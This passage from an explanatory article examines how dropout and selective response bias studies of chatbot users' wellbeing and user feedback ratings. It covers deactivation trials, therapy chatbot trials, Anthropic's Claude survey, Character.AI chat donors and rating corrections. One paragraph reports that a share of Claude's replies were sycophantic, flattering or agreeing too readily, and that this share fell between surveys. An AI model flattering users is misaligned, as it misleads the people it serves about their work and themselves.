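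Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the fourteen-day group relative to the control group (p = 0.03). Two weeks later the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.02), with 76.1% and 65.5% answering. Effects on emotional state and broader wellbeing were not significant. For the main result, Zhao and colleagues fitted their model to all the available answers, including those of people who later dropped out. This method is correct if the remaining answers are missing at random. They also reweighted the final answers to account for uneven dropout and got effects of similar size. Both approaches correct only for differences that the researchers had recorded.

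### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, offered people $100 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Every condition involved ChatGPT, so the trial can compare different ways of using it but can't compare using it with not using it.

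The companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describes a trial of close to 1,000 participants, which is the number who finished. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analyzed 981 (39%).

Some of the losses came from the researchers' own rules, which excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, took more than 72 hours to return a survey, or did not keep to their assigned mode. All of this behavior happened after assignment, so the chatbot could have influenced it. The rule about modes mainly removed people in the voice groups who preferred typing, because the voice groups could still type while the text groups had no access to voice.

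On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people in the voice groups ended 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people in the text groups, after adjustment for starting loneliness and time spent chatting. Small differences in dropout could produce a gap of this size. If, for example, 40% of a voice group and 37% of a text group completed the trial, Lee's method would trim 7.5% of the voice group's answers. That could move the group's average by about 0.06 points, given how much individual scores varied.

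The effect is doubtful even apart from dropout. The regression behind it has 4,896 reported degrees of freedom, which is consistent with five rows of data per participant. If the model treated those rows as separate people, its p-values are too small. Another model in the same paper, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, estimated a difference of 0.02 points with a standard error of 0.02.

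Fang and colleagues also found that loneliness fell slightly in all conditions and that people who chatted longer ended up lonelier. Random assignment can't show that chatbot use caused either result, because the study had no group without a chatbot and participants chose how long to chat. If people who were getting lonelier tended to quit, their dropout alone could explain the slight fall among those who finished.

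### Dropout from therapy chatbots

A Hong Kong trial lost more people from its chatbot group than from its control group, whereas the deactivation experiment lost more from its control group. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) gave 140 people ten short conversations with a rule-based chatbot over ten days and put 145 on a waiting list. After ten days, 118 chatbot users (84%) and 132 controls (91%) answered. At the one-month follow-up, 102 chatbot users (73%) and again 132 controls answered.

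Participants missing at one month had been more depressed before the trial, averaging 9.6 on the PHQ-9 depression scale, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed. Because the chatbot group lost more of them, its remaining members looked healthier, with an average score of 6.85 at one month against 7.14 for the controls. Tong and colleagues then used a mixed model, which takes account of each person's earlier scores. The estimated averages were 7.28 for the chatbot group and 7.33 for the controls, which removed most of the chatbot's apparent advantage.

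*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a generative therapy chatbot (44 people), ordinary ChatGPT (60) and no chatbot (43) over three weeks. Participants received access to the therapy app but no money. Compared with no chatbot, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 more points with the therapy chatbot and 2.47 more with ChatGPT.

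The paper reports dropout inconsistently. Its text says that 64% of the therapy group, 60% of the ChatGPT group and 65% of the controls completed the final survey, but its table of participants implies that 34%, 53% and 56% stayed. The researchers' test for uneven dropout (p = 0.08) matches the table.

Dropout can be similar across groups. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lost 28 of its 183 participants, about 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the control group. The researchers analyzed only those who finished. This is less risky when losses are this small and even, but the two groups could still have lost different kinds of people.

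### Which results survive

Lee's method needs individual scores, but published averages allow a rough version. If scores follow a bell curve, removing a share q from one end moves the average by

standard deviation × h / (1 − q)

where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. Removing 13.6%, for example, moves the average by 0.25 standard deviations. The ranges below leave out ordinary sampling error, so the real uncertainty is greater.

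| Result | Answered, treated / control | Trimmed | Reported difference | Range after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up AI: loneliness at the end (SD) | 85.9% / 74.3% | 13.6% of treated | −0.10 | −0.22 to +0.03 |
| Giving up AI: loneliness two weeks later (SD) | 76.1% / 65.5% | 14.0% of treated | −0.16 | −0.29 to −0.03 |
| Hong Kong: intention to use online self-help, ten days (1–7) | 84.3% / 91.0% | 7.4% of controls | +0.91 | +0.68 to +1.14 |
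| Hong Kong: depression, one month (0–27) | 72.9% / 91.0% | 20.0% of controls | −0.29 | −2.1 to +1.6 |
| Therapy chatbot: depression, dropout as in the text (0–27) | 63.6% / 65.1% | 2.3% of controls | −2.67 | −2.9 to −2.4 |
| Therapy chatbot: depression, dropout as in the table (0–27) | 34.1% / 55.8% | 38.9% of controls | −2.67 | −5.2 to −0.2 |

The Hong Kong rows use the standard deviation of the raw scores. In the loneliness rows, starting loneliness is assumed to explain three quarters of the variation in later loneliness, roughly as it did in the OpenAI and MIT trial. This halves the standard deviation, because only the unexplained variation counts. In the therapy chatbot rows, individual changes are assumed to have a standard deviation of 4 points, about what the trial's confidence interval implies.

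The only result that is clearly robust to dropout is that the Hong Kong chatbot made people more inclined to use online self-help, which is not a measure of wellbeing. The trial's estimated effect on depression at one month was close to zero, but given the dropout, the true effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm. Whether the therapy chatbot's effect on depression is robust depends on which dropout figures are correct.

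Differential dropout could easily make the loneliness result at the end of the deactivation experiment statistically insignificant, but is unlikely to account for all of it. The result would lose significance if the extra respondents in the fourteen-day group were about 0.08 standard deviations less lonely, relative to baseline, than the rest of that group. To reduce the estimated effect to zero, that difference would have to be about 0.73, close to the maximum that the assumed spread allows. A small reduction in loneliness is therefore still the most likely interpretation, and the larger difference at follow-up supports it.

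This reading still relies on the one-direction assumption, which is questionable here. The $80 bonus probably kept some people in the fourteen-day group who would otherwise have left, but two weeks without AI may have led others to quit who would have completed one day. In the Hong Kong trial, the daily tasks may have led some people to drop out, while others may have stayed because the chatbot was helping them.

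### Baseline scores and later deterioration

Researchers often check for biased dropout by testing whether baseline scores predict who leaves. In *Evaluation of an Online-Based Self-Help Program for Patients With Panic Disorder*, Lalk, Väth and colleagues (2025) randomized 156 German patients to a 12-week online program or to usual care. At the end, 70 of 82 patients in the program group and 61 of 74 in the control group filled in the panic scale. None of the baseline scores on the trial's main measures predicted dropout, and the researchers concluded that the data supported missing at random over missing not at random.

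That conclusion doesn't follow, because dropout may still depend on the missing 12-week score. Suppose 100 patients all start at 35 on the panic scale. Over 12 weeks, 50 improve to 25 and 50 worsen to 45. If 45 of the improved patients answer but only 25 of the others do, the respondents average about 32, while the true average is 35. Baseline scores can't predict dropout in this example because everyone had the same one.

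The trial was missing some data because of how patients were doing during it. When three control patients reported suicidal thoughts, the researchers contacted them and stopped collecting their questionnaires so that they could get help. Since all three were controls, their absence probably made the control group look healthier and the program look less effective.

The trial's main finding is better supported than the argument about missing data. Dropout was nearly equal between the groups, so Lee's method trims only 3.4% of the program group's answers. This changes the final gap of 2.8 points on the panic scale by about 0.6 points. Lalk and colleagues also planned several alternative analyses, including one that assumed patients who left the program fared like the control group.

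Dropouts and completers can look similar at baseline even when dropout is very uneven between groups. In *Efficacy of micro-video psychological training camp for reducing depression and anxiety*, a trial of video lessons, 36% of the treated group and 8% of the controls were missing after the course, yet dropouts and completers did not differ significantly on most baseline variables. Graupensperger (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, also found dropout unrelated to baseline symptoms, but this mattered little because 95% of the paid participants stayed.

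Kuta and colleagues tested whether their data were missing completely at random and got p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold for rejecting that hypothesis. However, a test on 147 people can easily miss a real pattern. The paper also reports that older participants were less likely to return and people with a favorable attitude toward AI were more likely to, which is inconsistent with data missing completely at random.

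### Outcomes the assistant cannot have changed

A company can also compare the respondents in each group on something the assistant could not change, such as age. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. If respondents average 41 years old under version A and 36 under version B, and the gap is too large to be luck, the versions have different kinds of respondents, so any difference in their wellbeing scores is suspect.

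This comparison is more relevant to a trial than the usual one between dropouts and people who stayed. If depressed people leave both groups equally often, dropouts will differ from those who stay, but the remaining respondents in the two groups may still be comparable.

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) say that a good negative control must be unaffected by the treatment and related to the hidden traits that could bias the result. They developed the check for experiments on users simulated by language models, where the simulated person can change with the treatment, but the same logic applies to human dropout. They measure the mismatch between groups by adding up the absolute differences in each category's share and halving the total. If group A's respondents are 50% young, 30% middle-aged and 20% old, and group B's are 40%, 35% and 25%, the mismatch is (10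 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 10 percentage points. Chance alone produces some mismatch, especially in small samples.

Age meets the first requirement but may fail the second, since people of the same age can differ greatly in wellbeing. Wellbeing measured before assignment is usually a better choice, and a company that never collected it could use chat activity from the month before the test. Lin and colleagues warn that a weakly related control can make the bias look smaller than it is. Even a strongly related control can miss bias that arises during the test, because it only describes people before the test began. If version B loses users who got worse during the test but had looked like everyone else beforehand, the two groups of respondents will match on every negative control and the comparison will still be wrong.

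## Surveys of Claude and Character.AI users: who returns and who shares their chats

In two recent surveys of chatbot users, the people with missing data had already answered one questionnaire, and their answers give some idea of how they differ from the rest. Anthropic surveyed Claude users in March 2026, and 28% of them responded again in September. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon asked users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, to share their chat histories, and 21% did.

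### Anthropic's two surveys

Anthropic published its study on December 2, 2026. According to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarizes the report, 2,192 people answered the survey in March and 624 of them answered again in September. They rated their life satisfaction, capability (how able and skilled they felt), self-knowledge and relationships. An AI also interviewed participants, and the researchers matched the answers to records of how much each person used Claude.

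In March, 92% of participants rated their capability positively, 85% their self-knowledge and 60% their relationships, while 70% said life was going well or very well. By September, the average capability score of the 624 participants who returned had fallen from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. The other three scores showed no statistically significant change. Within capability, agreement with the statement about building new skills and knowledge fell most, by 0.12 points. Among returning participants aged 18 to 24, the overall capability score fell by 0.27 points, three times the average fall.

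Both capability averages come from the same 624 people, so the fall can't have arisen because less confident users were more likely to return. It could have if Anthropic had compared the September answers with those of everyone surveyed in March. For example, if returners had always scored 4.2 and the others 4.4, that comparison would have shown a fall even though nobody had changed. However, the people who did not return may have changed by a different amount over the six months.

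The follow-up is missing 1,568 people, or 72% of the March sample. If Anthropic left some of them out at random, their absence would not bias the result. People who ignored the invitation or had stopped using Claude are a greater concern, because either choice may be related to their wellbeing. Faisal reports that outside experts criticized the high attrition, and that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, questioned whether the sample could represent other users.

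### What else changed between March and September

Even a complete second survey would have left the cause of the drop in scores uncertain. Many young people start school or a new job in September, and 虎嗅网 notes that Anthropic gives this as a possible reason for their lower scores. Someone in the first month of a new job may well feel less capable than they did in March, whether or not they use AI. Without a comparison group of people who do not use Claude, researchers cannot separate the effect of the season from the effect of using Claude. Following the same users until the next March would help account for the season, but not for other changes in their lives.

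The time of year may also have affected who answered. A student who has just moved to a new city has less time for a questionnaire, and their scores are also likely to have changed. This problem would remain even if every survey prompt reached people at a good moment in their day.

Claude also changed between the surveys. In spring, 8% of female users' conversations contained clearly sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree too readily, compared with 2.6% of male users' conversations. By September, these shares had dropped to 1% and 0.5%. Participants were therefore describing life with a somewhat different assistant in the second survey, and less flattery could plausibly make people feel a little less capable even if they hadn't lost any skill.

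The survey questions are another source of uncertainty. Anthropic wrote its own, and *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60 to 0.69 for them. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers to questions on the same subject agree. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Noisy scales do not bias an average by themselves, but they make a real change harder to detect, so "no significant change" in relationships or self-knowledge is weak evidence that nothing changed.

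Anthropic also acknowledges that its sample may be biased toward people who stayed, and that an observational study cannot show whether AI use affects wellbeing or wellbeing affects AI use.

### A tipping-point analysis

Nobody knows how the 1,568 people not seen again changed, but a tipping-point analysis can show how much they would have to have changed to overturn a finding. The analyst assumes an average change x among them, calculates the result for everyone, and varies x until the conclusion changes. The analyst then judges whether an x that large is believable.

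For the Claude survey the calculation is a weighted average:

overall change = 0.285 × (change among returners) + 0.715 × x

Each additional point of change among the missing people moves the overall result by about 0.72 points, and each additional point among the returners moves it by only 0.28. For capability, the returners' change was −0.09, so

overall change in capability = −0.026 + 0.715 × x

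This is zero when x = +0.036. The 624 returners lost about 56 points in total (624 × 0.09), so the overall fall disappears if the 1,568 missing people gained about 56 points, or 0.036 each on average. That would happen if 56 of them rose by one point and the rest did not change.

For life satisfaction, the returners' change was close to zero, so the overall change is about 0.715 × x, where x is the average change among the people who did not return. Whether life satisfaction "held steady" depends on how large a change can be ignored. If a fall of 0.09 is worth reporting for capability, a fall of the same size is worth reporting for life satisfaction. That would require x = −0.13, which would happen if about one in eight of the missing people had dropped by one point and the rest had not changed.

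| Assumed change among the missing (x) | Overall change in capability | Overall change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| 0 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| −0.37 | −0.29 | −0.26 |

The last column treats the returners' change in life satisfaction as exactly zero.

The fall in capability stops being statistically significant before it reaches zero. Suppose individual changes in capability have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the returners' average change is then 0.5 / √624 = 0.02, so an overall fall has to be larger than about 0.04 to be significant. (This assumes that the analyst fixes the gap between missing people and returners, so that the uncertainty about the returners carries over to everyone.) For the overall fall to remain significant, the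 missing people would have to have lost at least 0.02 points on average (x ≤ −0.02).

Both findings depend on how the people who did not return were doing. If they were doing worse than the returners, capability fell by more than reported, but life satisfaction probably fell too. If they were doing better, life satisfaction may have risen, and capability may not have fallen overall. Without information about them, a reader has no good reason to accept both findings as descriptions of the whole March sample.

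### Choosing plausible values of x

A tipping point is hard to interpret without a range of plausible values to compare it with. The analyst should choose that range before calculating the tipping point, because it is tempting afterwards to dismiss an inconvenient value as implausible.

One source for a value of x is the variation among people who returned. Over the same six months, the youngest returners lost 0.27 points on capability, while 凤凰网 reports that scores for building new skills rose slightly among people aged 55 and over. Setting x to −0.27 would assume that the missing people all did as badly as the youngest returners, which is possible but pessimistic.

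A different age mix among the missing people would have a much smaller effect. Suppose people aged 18 to 24 made up 10% of the returners and 20% of the missing. Returners aged 25 and over must then have lost 0.07 points on average, because 0.10 × 0.27 + 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.09. If missing people changed by the same amount as returners of their own age, x is −(0.20 × 0.27 + 0.80 × 0.07) = −0.11, only 0.02 from the returners' average of −0.09. For x to be far from −0.09, missing people must have changed by a different amount than returners of the same age.

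Anthropic has usage records for everyone, whether or not they answered, but these are unlikely to help detect such differences as much as module counts did at MindSpot, the Australian clinic. Anthropic found that time spent on Claude.ai, active days and number of conversations had almost no correlation with any of the four wellbeing scores, and that changes in use were mostly unrelated to changes in wellbeing. It is reassuring that heavy users were not worse off, but the weak correlations also mean that researchers can infer little from usage records about the wellbeing of people who dropped out.

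The March answers are more promising. How deliberately people used AI correlated at 0.36 with self-knowledge and 0.29 with relationships, but only 0.17 with life satisfaction. Attitudes toward AI were more strongly linked to life satisfaction. 凤凰网 reports that people who felt fully resigned to AI, accepting it reluctantly because they saw no way back, scored almost a full point lower on life satisfaction. If resigned people returned less often, Anthropic could give more weight to those who did return. But these associations are with how people were doing at one time. To improve the estimate of x, a March answer has to predict how someone changed by September, which is harder.

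Other studies can suggest how much respondents and nonrespondents may differ. The estimated gap at MindSpot was 2.5 points on a 27-point depression scale, or 9% of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same proportion is 0.37 points, which would give an overall fall in life satisfaction of 0.26. The comparison is crude because MindSpot's patients were in treatment and most were improving, so those who stopped early missed treatment that the others received. Claude users who skip a survey have not necessarily missed anything, so −0.37 is better used as a pessimistic limit than as a best guess.

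Participants in a US survey repeated during the COVID-19 pandemic were not patients, so their situation is closer to that of ordinary users. In *Uncovering survivorship bias in longitudinal mental health surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Czeisler, Wiley and colleagues (2021) followed 4,039 adults who had answered in April 2020 and were invited to later rounds. After adjusting for demographics, they found that people who answered only one of the four surveys were roughly 30% more likely to have had anxiety symptoms at the start, and roughly 40% more likely to have had depression symptoms, than those who answered all four.

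That gap would distort the average level of symptoms but not necessarily the trend. Czeisler and colleagues also found that people who had developed new symptoms of anxiety or depression since their first survey were more likely to miss later ones, with odds about 1.6 times as high. This could not have been seen from their first scores, which were healthy. The researchers concluded that analyzing only people who answer repeatedly can make the trend in a population's mental health look too good. If Claude users behave in the same way, x is below the returners' change, and the steady life satisfaction score is more suspect than the fall in capability.

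All of this concerns the 2,192 people who answered in March. Neither survey includes people who had stopped using Claude before then or who never agreed to take part. Anthropic found that its participants' life satisfaction was about equal to that of the public in the World Values Survey, an international study. Knowing x would not establish whether the same is true of Claude users in general.

### Character.AI users who shared their chats

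In the Character.AI study, participants who donated their chat histories were worse off than the rest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States. Six wellbeing questions covered life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. At the end of the survey, participants could donate their chat histories. To do this, they had to export their conversations with a browser extension, remove anything sensitive if they wished, and upload the file. In total, 237 people donated 4,664 chat sessions.

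The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), compares these 237 donors with the other participants. It uses logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changes the odds of donating when the others are held fixed. The coefficient for wellbeing was −0.19 (95% interval −0.32 to −0.07), which means each additional unit of wellbeing lowered the odds of donating by 17% (e^−0.19 ≈ 0.83). For someone with the average 21% chance of donating, being one unit lower in wellbeing would raise that chance to about 24%, and being one unit higher would lower it to about 18%.

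The logistic coefficient gives a rough estimate of the bias if wellbeing follows a bell curve with the same spread among donors and nondonors. The coefficient then equals the gap between their averages divided by the variance. With a standard deviation of 1, donors would average 0.19 lower than nondonors. Since nondonors are 79% of the sample, the donors' average would be 0.79 × 0.19 = 0.15 below the average of all 1,131 participants. The true gap could be larger or smaller because the coefficient compares people who are alike in age, relationship status, use and so on, while the bias depends on the overall difference between donors and nondonors.

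Single people, people who had used Character.AI for longer and people who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots were also more likely to donate. The supplement is inconsistent about how intensively donors used the site. According to its text, they used it more intensively than nondonors, but the regression coefficient is −0.57, which means less intensively. The difference affects the likely bias because Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. If intensive users donated less, as the regression indicates, donors' average wellbeing is probably further below nondonors' than the 0.19 suggests.

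The donated chats probably exaggerate how much Character.AI users look for comfort. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions, and 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Only 11.8% of all survey participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, though 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Some of this difference arises because donors contributed about 20 sessions each, and a single companionship session was enough for a donor to be counted. But people who confide more in chatbots were also more likely to donate their chats. A company that relied on donated chats would probably overestimate how lonely and open its typical user is.

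Results based on the questionnaire alone do not have this problem. Among all 1,131 participants, for instance, those who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing (a coefficient of −0.48). For analyses of the chats, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimates who donates and the outcome together to try to correct for unmeasured traits that affect both. Their equation for who donates includes only length of use, gender, age and being single. It omits wellbeing, self-disclosure and intensity of use, all of which predicted donation in the other regression. Correcting for these measured traits therefore depends on statistical assumptions about unmeasured ones.

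It is unclear why less happy users were more willing to share their chats. They may have had more to say about the chatbot's part in their lives, or have wanted researchers to understand it. Sharing chats also differs from answering another questionnaire, so someone who donated a chat history might still ignore a follow-up survey six months later. All 1,131 users had completed the first survey, so the donation figures don't cover users who never opened it. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that missing users are always the unhappy ones.

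An analyst of the Claude survey should therefore also consider positive values of x. Suppose the people who did not return started with the same average capability score as the returners but ended 0.19 standard deviations higher, the same gap as between Character.AI nondonors and donors. If capability scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, that gap is 0.11 points, which makes x about +0.02. Capability across the whole March sample would then have fallen by 0.01 instead of 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change.

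## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbot replies

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and users can click one or ignore both. The clicks arrive continuously, without a survey, which makes them a tempting substitute for wellbeing data. Ratings can also be missing, and here the response probability p is the chance that a given reply gets a rating. The bias may also run in the opposite direction.

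### Who clicks

Users rate very few replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations contained a rating. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), a study of AI comments on English learners' essays, students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. Just 71 students gave about 400 of the 588 ratings, while another 188 gave one each.

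Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *UXBench* that clicking a rating button does almost nothing to help users with their task. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, they found 16,317 signs of dissatisfaction. More than 90% of these were repeated or rephrased requests, and only 65 were clicks on the dislike button. People sometimes repeat a request for reasons other than dissatisfaction, but open complaints alone outnumbered dislikes by three to one.

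If users gain so little from rating a reply, those with strong reactions should be the most likely to do it. The Google data modestly support this. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each developer's next message. A clearly positive or negative message followed 32 of the 200 or so rated replies (16%), compared with about 8% of all replies. The numbers are small, and most rated replies were not followed by a clearly positive or negative message.

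Dissatisfied people probably have more reason to react, because they still need something. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages, and attributes this to satisfied users ending the conversation. In the Google data, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. These were typed messages, though, and people may use buttons differently.

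Clicks can also be mostly positive, as in the essay study, where 92% of the ratings were likes. Whether satisfied users are more likely to click depends on how many of all the replies were good. Suppose 75% of a chatbot's ratings are positive. If 95% of all its replies were good, bad replies were about six times as likely as good ones to get a rating. If only 60% were good, bad replies were half as likely as good ones to get a rating.

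Dissatisfied users may also stop using the chatbot, which can raise its average rating even if the remaining users are no happier with it. Google developers whose messages were more negative during one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15).

### Complaining about a product, staying silent about oneself

Clicking thumbs-down takes a second and registers a complaint about a product, while answering a wellbeing question requires people to think about how they are doing, which can be painful if they are doing badly. The same person might click thumbs-down on a wrong answer and then close a survey about loneliness without answering it.

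Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) report in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that negative feedback is typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely as positive feedback, which would make the average rating too low. But in the US pandemic survey, people who had developed new symptoms of anxiety or depression were more likely to miss later rounds, which made average wellbeing look too high. Neither tendency is universal. Among Character.AI users, for example, those who were less happy were more willing to donate their chats.

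A correction designed for ratings can therefore make a wellbeing score less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the respondent mean was 6.76 and the true mean was 6.20. Suppose the company assumes that unhappy users are 2.5 times as likely to answer, as they might be with ratings, and divides their weight by 2.5. The 20 answers of 3 then count as 8 answers, the 320 answers of 7 keep their full weight, and the average rises to (320 × 7 + 8 × 3) / 328 = 6.90, which increases the bias from 0.56 to 0.70.

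Even a perfect correction would only recover what users thought of the replies at the time, and people can like a reply they later regret acting on.

### Re-weighting by topic

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, want to estimate the share of all replies that users would find satisfactory. Their basic method has four steps.

1. Convert the text of each conversation into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that conversations with similar content have similar numbers. An algorithm then groups them into topics and sets aside any that fit no topic.
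2. For each topic, count the replies, the ratings and the thumbs-up. Ratings divided by replies gives the topic's rating rate.
3. Estimate the share of good replies in each topic from its share of thumbs-up. Where a topic has few ratings, the model pulls its estimate toward the average of the other topics, so that three thumbs-down in a rare topic do not count as proof that every reply there was bad.
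4. Average the topics, weighting each by its number of replies and not by its number of ratings.

Here is an invented example with two topics.

| Topic | Replies | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework questions | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 72 (90%) |
| Debugging code | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 80 (40%) |

The plain average is 152 thumbs-up out of 280 ratings, or 54%. It is low because debugging accounts for most of the ratings but only a fifth of the replies. Weighting by share of replies instead gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

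This is correct if the ratings are missing at random given the topic, meaning that within each topic users rate good and bad replies equally often. That is doubtful because, for example, people whose program still crashes after debugging help have more reason to rate the reply than people whose program now runs.

### Different truths behind the same clicks

Suppose users gave 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down to 1,000 replies on one topic, and that they clicked honestly. All of these situations would produce those counts:

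| Share of replies that were good | Good replies rated | Bad replies rated | How many times likelier a bad reply is to get a rating (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 0.5 |
| 33% | 20 of 333 (6%) | 40 of 667 (6%) | 1 |
| 50% | 20 of 500 (4%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 2 |
| 80% | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 8 |

The company has only two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, from which to estimate three unknowns: the share of replies that are good, the rate at which users rate good replies, and the rate at which they rate bad ones. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and as with the wellbeing scores, more data of the same kind would not solve it.

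If the company knew k, it could work out the answer. With U thumbs-up and D thumbs-down,

share of good replies = k × U / (k × U + D)

Simple re-weighting by topic amounts to setting k to 1, which gives 33% here. Setting k to 1.5 gives 43%, and setting it to 6 gives 75%. So even a company that accepts Morandi and Viswanathan's typical range could not tell whether most of these replies were good.

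### A test with simulated ratings

To test their corrections, Morandi and Viswanathan needed data where they knew the quality of every reply. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with four AI replies each, which GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 replies and counted a score of 7 or more as good. The algorithm sorted the replies into 18 topics but could not place nearly half of them, so the researchers dropped those. Of the 10,232 replies that remained, 62.5% were good.

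They then simulated the clicks, giving each topic its own rating rate for good replies (between 2% and 12%) and its own k, drawn at random between 1 and a maximum that they varied.

Their more elaborate models are Bayesian, meaning they start from prior assumptions about which values are plausible and adjust them to the data. One version allows good and bad replies in each topic to have different rating rates but assumes little about those rates. The informed version assumes that users rate around 7% of good replies and that k is around 2.5, with a fairly wide range for each. Neither version assumes much about the share of good replies. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

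| Maximum k | Plain average | Re-weighting by topic | Separate rates, weak assumptions | Separate rates, informed assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The informed model was off by 4 to 13 points throughout. According to the paper's abstract, the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points over the same range, but the detailed results show an error of only 2.5 points when users rated good and bad replies equally often. In that case the informed model did worst, because it corrected for a bias that did not exist. The abstract also lists an error of 22 to 33 points for models with weak assumptions, but that figure applies only when the maximum k is 10.

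The informed model also had an advantage that a real company might lack, because its assumed rate of 7% is exactly the middle of the range that the researchers used to simulate the clicks. The median k in the four rows is 1, 1.7, 3.2 and 5.5, and the model's errors were smallest in the rows with medians of 1.7 and 3.2, which are closest to its assumed k of 2.5.

With a maximum k of 10, the informed model estimated that 55% of replies were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times at this setting, and the intervals contained the true value every time. But they were typically 40 percentage points wide, too wide to tell a mediocre assistant from a good one.

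How well a model fits the clicks does not show which estimate is right. Simple re-weighting put the share of good replies at 36%, yet it predicted the observed counts almost as well as the informed model did. This is expected given Molenberghs and colleagues' proof.

The scores in this test came from GPT-4 rather than from real users' clicks, so the test cannot establish how k behaves in practice. The scores also measure the quality of replies, not wellbeing.

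### Finding out how users click

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company set its assumptions from its own dashboard. Their shortcut sets k to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which is correct only if half of all replies are good. In the example with 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, the shortcut sets k to 2, and the formula then gives 50% good replies because the shortcut already assumed that figure.

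The researchers deny that this is circular, because they allow ranges wide enough to cover a wrong guess. Wide ranges better reflect the uncertainty, but the missing number is still unknown. The method is better suited to tracking change. A company that fixes k once can see whether quality later rises or falls, provided that users' clicking habits stay the same.

A better way to estimate k is to have people judge a random sample of all replies, including those that users didn't rate. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend such a sample as a check. If the judges find that 80% of the sampled replies are good, k in the example must be 8, and the company can use that value in later months. This method doesn't work for wellbeing because only the user can report how lonely they feel, whereas an outsider can often judge whether an answer about tax law was correct.

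AI models could judge every reply cheaply, but they miss many of the problems users notice. Hong and colleagues gave 26 general models 2,000 replies, half of which had received negative feedback. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89% of the good replies but only 62% of the bad ones. A smaller model that the researchers trained on about 17,000 rated replies recognized 72% of the bad ones. But its training ratings came from the people who click, so its judgments may extend their bias to the replies nobody rated.

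In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in AI replies and had models revise them with and without simulated user feedback. In cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that revision just 55% of the time when the larger of two models wrote the revisions, and 81% of the time when the smaller one did.

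### Learning from replies that people copy

Companies can also record what users do without being asked, such as copying a reply. These signals are more plentiful than ratings, and companies can use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much users will like a reply and is then used to train an assistant. But people often like a reply without copying it. They may paste a useful fact into a document, but they rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. The obvious training method, which treats copied replies as liked and all others as disliked, would therefore produce a reward model that gives casual chat low scores.

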